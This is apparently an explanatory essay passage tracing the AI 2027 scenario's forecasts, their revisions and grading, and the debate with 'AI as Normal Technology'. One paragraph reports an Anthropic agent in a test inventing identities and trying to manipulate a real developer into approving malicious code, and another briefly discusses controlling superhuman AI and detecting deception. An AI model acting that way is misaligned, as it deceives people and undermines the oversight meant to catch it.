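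Both sides expect AI research to speed up without a sudden jump. Alexander pointed out that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, as Mount Everest's is. How fast progress can get depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if that time rapidly approaches zero. Rounds of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on would all fit into one year, like the shrinking doublings in the timelines model. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit. A minimum time per round therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows a very fast takeoff, since 12 doublings are a 4,096-fold increase.

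Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. Alexander replied that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. He also questioned their claim that people are close to the limit in forecasting. In 1980, he argued, they might have taken professional pundits for the limit, but superforecasters later did better. The guide answers that this supports their view, because people improved through better training and tools, and AI is another tool. This is a good reply as long as people still add something to what the AI produces.

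Alexander thinks controlling superhuman AI would be like defending against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, rather than ordinary criminals. A good password stops most criminals but not Mossad, so spy agencies also have to make sure their own staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can examine an AI's internals, put several barriers in its way and use other AIs to detect deception. But those other AIs have to be trustworthy, which was also Kokotajlo's objection to Buterin.

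*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that badly behaved systems will fail in minor jobs before anyone gives them important ones. Alexander's counterexample was Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was soon back in use. A 2026 incident partly supports both sides. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), an Anthropic agent in a permissive test invented identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. The test revealed the behavior and no known harm resulted, but the agent had already contacted someone outside the test.

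Another objection was about which risks deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might show that it is really zero. One example is the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is speculative in this sense and nuclear war is not. Alexander replied that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He compared their attitude to that of people in early March 2020 who thought it too speculative to expect a pandemic. But he acknowledged that they never explicitly advise governments to ignore such risks. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, and they object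 mainly to restricting people's freedom because of contested beliefs.

Finally, Alexander argued that people should start preparing for anything stranger than normal AI even if it is 50 to 100 years away, as earlier generations should have done for climate change and antibiotic resistance. He guessed that Narayanan and Kapoor had that timeline in mind, though they had given no number. They answer that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully prepared for computers. Their analogy is a good argument against detailed plans but a weaker one against modest precautions. They already support many such precautions, and Alexander called them perhaps 75% allies.

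### What the two teams agreed on

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which came out in November. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it with him.

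They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They defined strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could beat experts on nearly all current tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this shows about real jobs, including AI research |
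| Reliability | At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at tasks as simple as booking a flight | Whether a fix will probably come within ten years or take much longer |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls will be enough for superhuman AI |
| Transparency | Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models | No dispute stated |
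| Self-improvement | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether automated research would cause an explosion or stall for lack of real-world data |

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. All five expected strong AGI to arrive after 2028, but the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", since their medians at the time ran from 2030 to 2035. The central dispute remained. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from slow contact with the world. The AI 2027 team thinks AI could get most of the way there by automating research.

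### What had come due by late 2026

A reader of the joint article asked what evidence would most change each side's mind. The article does not list such evidence, but its authors' commitments suggest some answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that strong AGI in use within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. They add in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would also count against their view, as would AI clearly beating human teams at forecasting. They set no deadline for their prediction about forecasting, and a draw between AI and human teams would not refute it.

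The AI 2027 team thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, and expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automated AI research. The most damaging result for their view would be if a company fully automated its research but didn't make much faster progress. By November 2026 it was still too early for either side's main test, although the AI 2027 team was forecasting superhuman AI researchers for 2027.

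Two of their shared expectations already look too cautious. They had written that AI would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the lack of detail in Google's account but agreed that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

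The teams had also expected that in early 2029, AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*. The proof had a human co-author, and some people may not count mathematics as science, but it is hard to reconcile with the joint article's cautious forecast. Both sides had underestimated AI, even though agreement between opponents can seem especially trustworthy.

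The evidence on adoption favors Narayanan and Kapoor more. In May 2026, Thompson accepted their account of the labor market because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November, Lee Vinsel told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). But *AI 2027* also forecast gradual adoption before strong AGI, so this evidence does little to decide between the two accounts.

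The two sides read the evidence on self-improvement differently. METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. In AI 2027's calculations, doubling the overall pace requires tripling the speed of algorithmic progress, which happens with Agent-2 in January 2027. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, was wary of METR's estimate because Anthropic had commissioned it, had redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public.

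In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cited METR's finding as one of his reasons for now expecting superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thanks Larsen, of the AI 2027 team, for working on much of the essay with him, so his change of mind is not independent of that team.

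Narayanan disagreed in a 2026 note about a chart of automation at Anthropic. He argued that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that even automating the whole process might not speed up progress. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, and he sees only moderate gains in how quickly they release software. He expects people to keep doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task, which would also keep them in control. But he thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could end that control, a danger close to the one AI 2027 describes. He would rather regulate such loops than limit computing power.

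### A dated story and a historical analogy

The two documents are open to different kinds of error. AI 2027's dates and details make it easy to check, but a story about one invention tends to treat it as the cause of everything else. The guide notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did better on technology than on society. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a related complaint in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which accuses writers of "speculative non-fiction about AGI" of offering sweeping visions of a transformed society.

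Narayanan and Kapoor draw on several earlier technologies, which protects them from overreacting to each new model. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. They told new readers that neither this disappointment nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to accept or reject their argument. This position is consistent, but it means that most news about AI's abilities can't count against them.

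A historical analogy can fail when the new technology differs from the old ones in the way that matters most. Electric motors could not help factory owners redesign their factories, but AI might help companies reorganize around it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. If the analogy comes without dates, it is also hard to tell when it has stopped working. Critics accused AI 2027 of frightening people into believing it, but people can also believe an account because it is comforting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* remains popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true.

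## Later dates, misread headlines and the first scoring, November 2025 to February 2026

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now told people AGI would come around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Critics treated this as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus told readers they could rest more easily, but added that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed the changing date among its entries. It quoted an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who responded "bro what", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who complained that "timelines keep expanding".

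### Eight years of changing medians

In a January 2026 post on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland compiled the median dates for AGI (here meaning roughly TED-AI) that he and Kokotajlo had given since 2018.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
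| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the early dates are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland guessed that this implied a median of 2070. The date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

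By far the largest changes came before AI 2027. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier. Lifland at first assumed that people in AI safety were biased toward short timelines, but moved his own date earlier after he badly underestimated progress on two tests. He thinks his move from 2038 to 2035 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. This supports the suspicion that the authors' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never met.

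Some of the movement in 2025 was to be expected. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every month, the median date would always be the same number of months away, so nine months without AGI would move it nine months later. But between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, so they had also changed their minds.

A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog respected the team's honesty but complained that it added a delay every time it discussed its timelines, which gave him little confidence in its ability to predict anything. The complaint is reasonable, because forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, and Kokotajlo's last four had all moved later. However, his revisions before those had moved earlier, and so did the team's next one, in April 2026.

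### What the December model changed

On December 31, 2025, the team replaced its April models with the AI Futures Model, which covers both timelines and takeoff. The AI Futures Project describes the model as having three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder. As in the old model, it starts from the trend in METR's time horizons. It adds a guess about how long a horizon an automated coder needs, then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

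The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher and depends on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An automated coder can run experiments quickly, but somebody still has to decide which ones to run on a limited supply of chips. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how quickly the AI improves itself.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The April time-horizon model, with accelerating growth, had forecast one in January 2027. The team divided the five-year difference as follows.

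| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it becomes a superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
| New estimates for the settings, mostly for how time horizons grow | About 1 year later |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | About 1 year later |

Only about seven months of this shift came from time horizons growing more slowly than the April model had assumed. The team wrote that better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. In moving its dates later, the team was therefore mainly admitting that its first model had been wrong. Peter Johnson had already pointed out part of the error to the team in the spring, when he noted that the model neglected diminishing returns.

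The new model still depends heavily on the shape of one curve, which was titotal's main objection to the old one. With Kokotajlo's settings, an automated coder arrives in 2029 if the doubling of time horizons speeds up, and in 2034 if it stays steady. If it stays steady at the faster pace seen since 2024, the date is 2030. Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, and worried that by 2027 METR would stop measuring it because long tasks are expensive to build and time.

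The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. If AI's contribution to research first doubled in six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months in the April model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if research taste is the only thing that improves, and ten would take 13 years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the new model also includes growth in computing power, which speeds things up. The team is very unsure of the 1.2 figure. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling is faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as quickly as in the April model.

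Both men combined the model's output with their own judgment. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of taking until after 2085. Kokotajlo felt that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He also had private information that pointed to shorter timelines, and planned to revisit the question within a few months.

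### Doomsday postponed

Newspapers reported the new model as a later date for AI catastrophe. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted, opened by saying that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" (Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo and his collaborators as "backpedaling" and reported that they now expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to 2034.

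The business magazine Inc. strayed furthest from the scenario. Its article, which a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In AI 2027, however, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and people die in 2030 in one of the two endings.

In its January correction, the AI Futures Project complained that Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was once confident about 2027. It also identified two errors that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all made. They had compared 2027, the team's old mode (its single most likely year), with new dates based on median settings. They had also attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's settings.

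Together, these errors made the change look much bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, an earlier milestone than superintelligence, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would think he had postponed superintelligence by seven years. Lifland has always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo, so attributing Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo created a delay that neither had announced.

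The team accepted some of the blame, admitting that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. A note on the website had identified the settings as Lifland's, but the team switched the default to Kokotajlo's anyway. In the comments on a copy of the correction, a member of the AI Futures Project said the team had written to every publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article was mistaken.

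### How far the title was to blame

Lifland has since told AXRP that readers focused on dates more than the team had expected, partly because of the name "AI 2027". He thought this did some good, because many people came to take seriously the idea that AGI could arrive soon. But some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. He thought journalists had credited his settings to Kokotajlo because Kokotajlo is better known.

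People thought the team was confident because a year in a title looks like a prediction, and most people who heard of AI 2027 never read the passages about uncertainty. Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so the authors knew on the first day that the name was too simple. Using the median year would have been awkward too, since the authors disagreed about it, but a title without a year would have avoided the problem.

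The title is a weaker excuse for the other mistakes. It didn't cause anyone to confuse Lifland's settings with Kokotajlo's, and a reporter who had read the story's ending would not have dated the end of the world to April 2027. Even eWeek, which noted that Kokotajlo had never presented 2027 as a certainty, said it was his "central estimate" when the scenario was published. At that time 2027 was the year he thought most likely, but his central estimate was later.

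### Sixty years without an explosion

Some skeptics rejected the scenario without relying on the new dates. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), dated November 30, a month before the new model came out, compared AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book with what had happened in AI since 2023. El Louadi, who works at a management school in Tunis, argued that both works depend on a chain of ideas from Bostrom and the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965. The chain requires AI that keeps improving itself, AI that forms its own strategies, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He found no example of any of them.

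He wrote that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains that leveled off after a cycle or two, and that people had invented every major new method. Measured performance rose smoothly with data and computing power, with no point at which AI began to speed up its own improvement. Spending on research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

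The MMLU figures are weak evidence because the test's maximum score is 100, so a model that scores 90 can't gain another 16 points. The smooth curve is weak evidence too, because it relates performance to what developers put in, and in AI 2027 the explosion happens because AI supplies far more research labor than people could. His point about who invents new methods is better, since the plot requires AI to take over that work.

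But AI 2027 also predicts no intelligence explosion by November 2025. In its scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by only 50% in early 2026. El Louadi's evidence would count heavily against someone who had expected an explosion by then, but it does little to show whether he or the AI 2027 team is right. He counts the sixty years since Good as evidence against an explosion, but for almost all of that time no AI could write a useful program, let alone do research. He concedes that his data do not rule out a later acceleration. METR has since estimated that AI assistance caused most of an acceleration at Anthropic, which is closer to what he was looking for, though people were still directing the research.

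El Louadi would rather governments dealt with job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power, which he classes as observable risks. He calls talk of extinction an ideological distraction, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little evidence that it distracts the public. His table is not entirely consistent, because the observable risks include more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is also a forecast.

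Steven Novella, a neurologist who hosts a podcast on scientific skepticism, took almost the opposite view of the dates in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026). He considered the scenario unlikely, but he thought the timeline, which he had seen experts criticize most, was a small problem. He asked, "OK – add 20 years to the scenario. Does that make you feel much better?" He thought nobody could predict what an autonomous general AI would do, and that companies and countries would keep racing to build one. He also rejected the idea that AI is all hype. People had said the same of online shopping in the 1990s, and he thought they had a point then but were wrong in the long run.

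Novella is right that a later date doesn't make the plot any safer, since Agent-4 would be just as dangerous in 2047. But he acknowledges that the extra 20 years would matter a great deal, because people could use them to look for solutions. Kannegieter had made the same argument about Aschenbrenner's dates. Novella suggests a set of laws for AI, such as never lying and never concealing anything. OpenBrain's Spec already contains rules of this kind, so more time would help only if researchers used it to learn how to check that a model had absorbed them.

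### Grading the 2025 predictions

By February 2026 the team could compare the first nine months of the story with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the story predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

The leading company's valuation gives a rough example of how this works. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the story, the valuation reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. On this simple count, the actual pace was 2/6, or about 0.33, of the pace in the story.

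| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| AI agents as personal assistants | On sale, but few people use them | Right |
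| Coding agents | Work more like employees, taking instructions in chat programs such as Slack | Mostly right, but little use through Slack |

Overall, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July 2026 they added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. If growth didn't slow down, that would put the takeoff between about August 2027 and December 2028.

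The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They thought these were less informative about AI's abilities, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

The choice of comparison can matter even more. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve the team had shown on its website. People who judged AI progress by that famous graph therefore saw it falling behind the forecast, when it was slightly ahead of the model the graph was supposed to illustrate.

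Forecasters in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but concluded that the overshoot gave forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. The survey's forecasters underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half, and AI 2027's revenue forecast was more accurate.

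The worst result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which grew at only 17% of the predicted pace, according to the team's exchange with a writer on Second Thoughts. The team called this score harsh because it came mostly from a mistaken starting point. AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools made programmers slower. By the end of the year, AI was helping about as much as the team had originally thought it was at the beginning.

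This is more serious than one bad score out of 15, because the whole takeoff depends on AI speeding up research. The speedup is also the quantity with the worst data. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that when Anthropic asked users of its Opus 4.6 model how much it sped them up, they gave answers from 30% to 700%. The reader suspected that the true effect was larger than the team thought. The team answered, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift."

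The writer on Second Thoughts also objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacenter construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The team replied that revenue measures this fairly directly and had by then passed the scenario's prediction.

### Marking their own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote the predictions, decided how to combine them and judged the results. This doesn't seem to have helped them much in the numerical part, since they published their spreadsheet and chose the averaging method that made them look worse.

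Lifland and Kokotajlo had more freedom in scoring the written predictions, and they judged most of them to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted that AI companies would have a document setting out how their models should behave. They marked this as correct but admitted that it was already true when they published the scenario. AI 2027 also predicted that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Grok later called itself MechaHitler, which they listed as a possible counterexample but left unresolved, because a footnote had excluded cases in which users provoked the AI and this one was partly provoked. An outside judge might have marked the prediction wrong.

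They did count some clear misses. The race between American companies was much closer than in the story, as Harms had expected. AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of AI research.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noticed that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about alignment the way they can grade its predictions about test scores. A company's statement that its model is aligned remains only a claim until something goes badly wrong. The predictions that matter most to the plot may therefore be the last ones anyone can check. The year 2025 was also the easiest part of the story to predict. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be very confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

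### What the skeptics have staked

Few skeptics have recorded predictions that others can grade in this way. They include Basch and Kulveit, who made bets with the team in spring 2025, and Taylor Lunt, a programmer who published a list of predictions. None of their deadlines has passed.

| Skeptic | Prediction | Stake | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basch | No superhuman coder | $100 against $100 | End of 2028 |
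| Kulveit | AI 2027 proves less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story | $800 against the team's $100 | April 2028 |
| Lunt | AI has not automated AI research, and many related claims | None | End of 2027 |

The bet is at even odds, so Basch had reason to take it if he thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2028 was less likely than not. Lifland thought so too when the team took the bet, since his overall median was 2030. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the software entrepreneur Guillermo Rauch will decide who wins. He may find it difficult to judge, because the milestone concerns what a company can do internally, and AI 2027 predicts that companies will keep their best models private.

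The judges for Kulveit's bet will come from a list that includes Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the three best AIs at the time. They'll have to compare two very different stories, so the result will depend heavily on how they treat an event that happens late.

The February scoring suggests that the two bets could turn out differently. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It would arrive around March 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace and around November 2027 at 75%, so Basch would lose either way if the pace held. But even at 75%, the events of December 2027 wouldn't happen until about December 2028, eight months after the judges decide Kulveit's bet. The judges could therefore find AI 2027 less accurate than the 2021 story even if it had the order of events right.

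Lunt wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he imagined gloating over eggnog at Christmas 2027 and realized that this wouldn't count unless he had published his predictions first. He expects that AI won't outperform most coders or AI researchers, and won't substantially speed up software projects. He also expects that no spies will steal a model's weights and no president will seriously discuss nationalizing AI. He does think that AI will be able to beat many video games it hasn't seen before, and that the market for AI companies will at least double.

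His main reason is that language models, in his view, are good only at shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, and not at deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection. GPT-3, for example, passes information through 96 layers to produce each word or fragment of a word, then starts again with little more than the text so far. He compares this to a person trying to solve a hard problem while losing their memory every ten seconds. He admits that the argument rests on his own experience of programming with AI and that he can't prove it.

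Lunt also thinks that Kokotajlo's 2021 story did so well because it relied on intuition, and that AI 2027 went wrong by relying on elaborate calculations. Kokotajlo agrees that the 2021 story was almost entirely intuitive. But in December 2025 he moved toward later dates because of the model, against his intuition. If Lunt is right about intuition, he should have expected Kokotajlo's earlier dates to be better.

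When Lunt posted the list on LessWrong, one of AI 2027's authors replied that he seemed to be saying only that timelines were longer than 2027, and that "we actually all agree on that" (*My AI Predictions for 2027*). The author asked for the year in which Lunt would put the chance at 50%. Without that year or odds for each prediction, it's hard to know how much Lunt would be conceding if some of the predictions failed.

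At least one of Lunt's predictions already looks doubtful. He predicted that AI would make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter that month. Lunt had attributed AI's success in mathematics contests to its having seen millions of similar problems, but no model could have memorized a proof that nobody had found before. His predictions about spies, presidents and automated research cover another year.

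Lunt worries that, if he is right, people in 2028 may remember AI 2027 as they remember the apocalypse predicted for 2012, and take work on AI alignment no more seriously than that prediction. He wants the work to continue because he expects AI to become a major problem eventually. The headlines of January 2026 suggest that his worry is reasonable, since they presented a forecast that had moved by two or three years as a failed prophecy.

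## The forecasts return to 2027, April to December 2026

On April 2, 2026, three months after the headlines about a postponed doomsday, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In it, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

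Much of the change came from METR's time horizons. METR's revised measurements showed faster growth, and new models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept up the quick pace of 2024 and 2025. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55.

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. This change is much less well supported than the first, since no measurement shows what horizon an automated coder requires. The team also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than the team did.

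### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the team wanted to depend less on time horizons. People disagreed about whether the trend would bend upward, as titotal had pointed out a year earlier, and it wasn't clear that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date.

Their favorite was coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method tracks the amount above 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought uplift was currently 2, the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Growing the amount above 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

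The result depends heavily on the first number, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. The calculation gives May 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts from 4.

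The growth rate has a similar problem, because the survey figures behind it aren't strictly comparable. The figure from surveys at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo partly allowed for this by choosing a slower doubling time than the surveys implied.

The other new method used revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

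The table shows how the median forecasts for an automated coder had changed by August. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Kokotajlo and Lifland, published his own forecast for the first time.

| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | None | None | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
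| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three. The team admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

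The AI Futures Project also graded AI 2027 again, and now put real progress at 70–90% of the story's pace. It conceded that China had apparently not "woken up" by mid-2026, as Harms had expected, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were probably less secure than OpenBrain is at the same point in the story. The largest numerical error was about public concern. The survey the team used to measure it had shown no increase, although the team said AI seemed a much bigger issue than a year earlier.

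From August, the team based its dates on the assumption that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Its documents had previously implied the opposite, though some of the forecasters had been making this assumption all along. The assumption behind the team's earlier medians is therefore slightly unclear, which affects how the forecasts can be judged.

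### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The biggest revision followed a report from METR on November 5. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

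METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on "around twice" the old rate, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

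Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

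Salvaggio was wary of these results partly because Anthropic had commissioned them. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, so the redactions are his stronger reason for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

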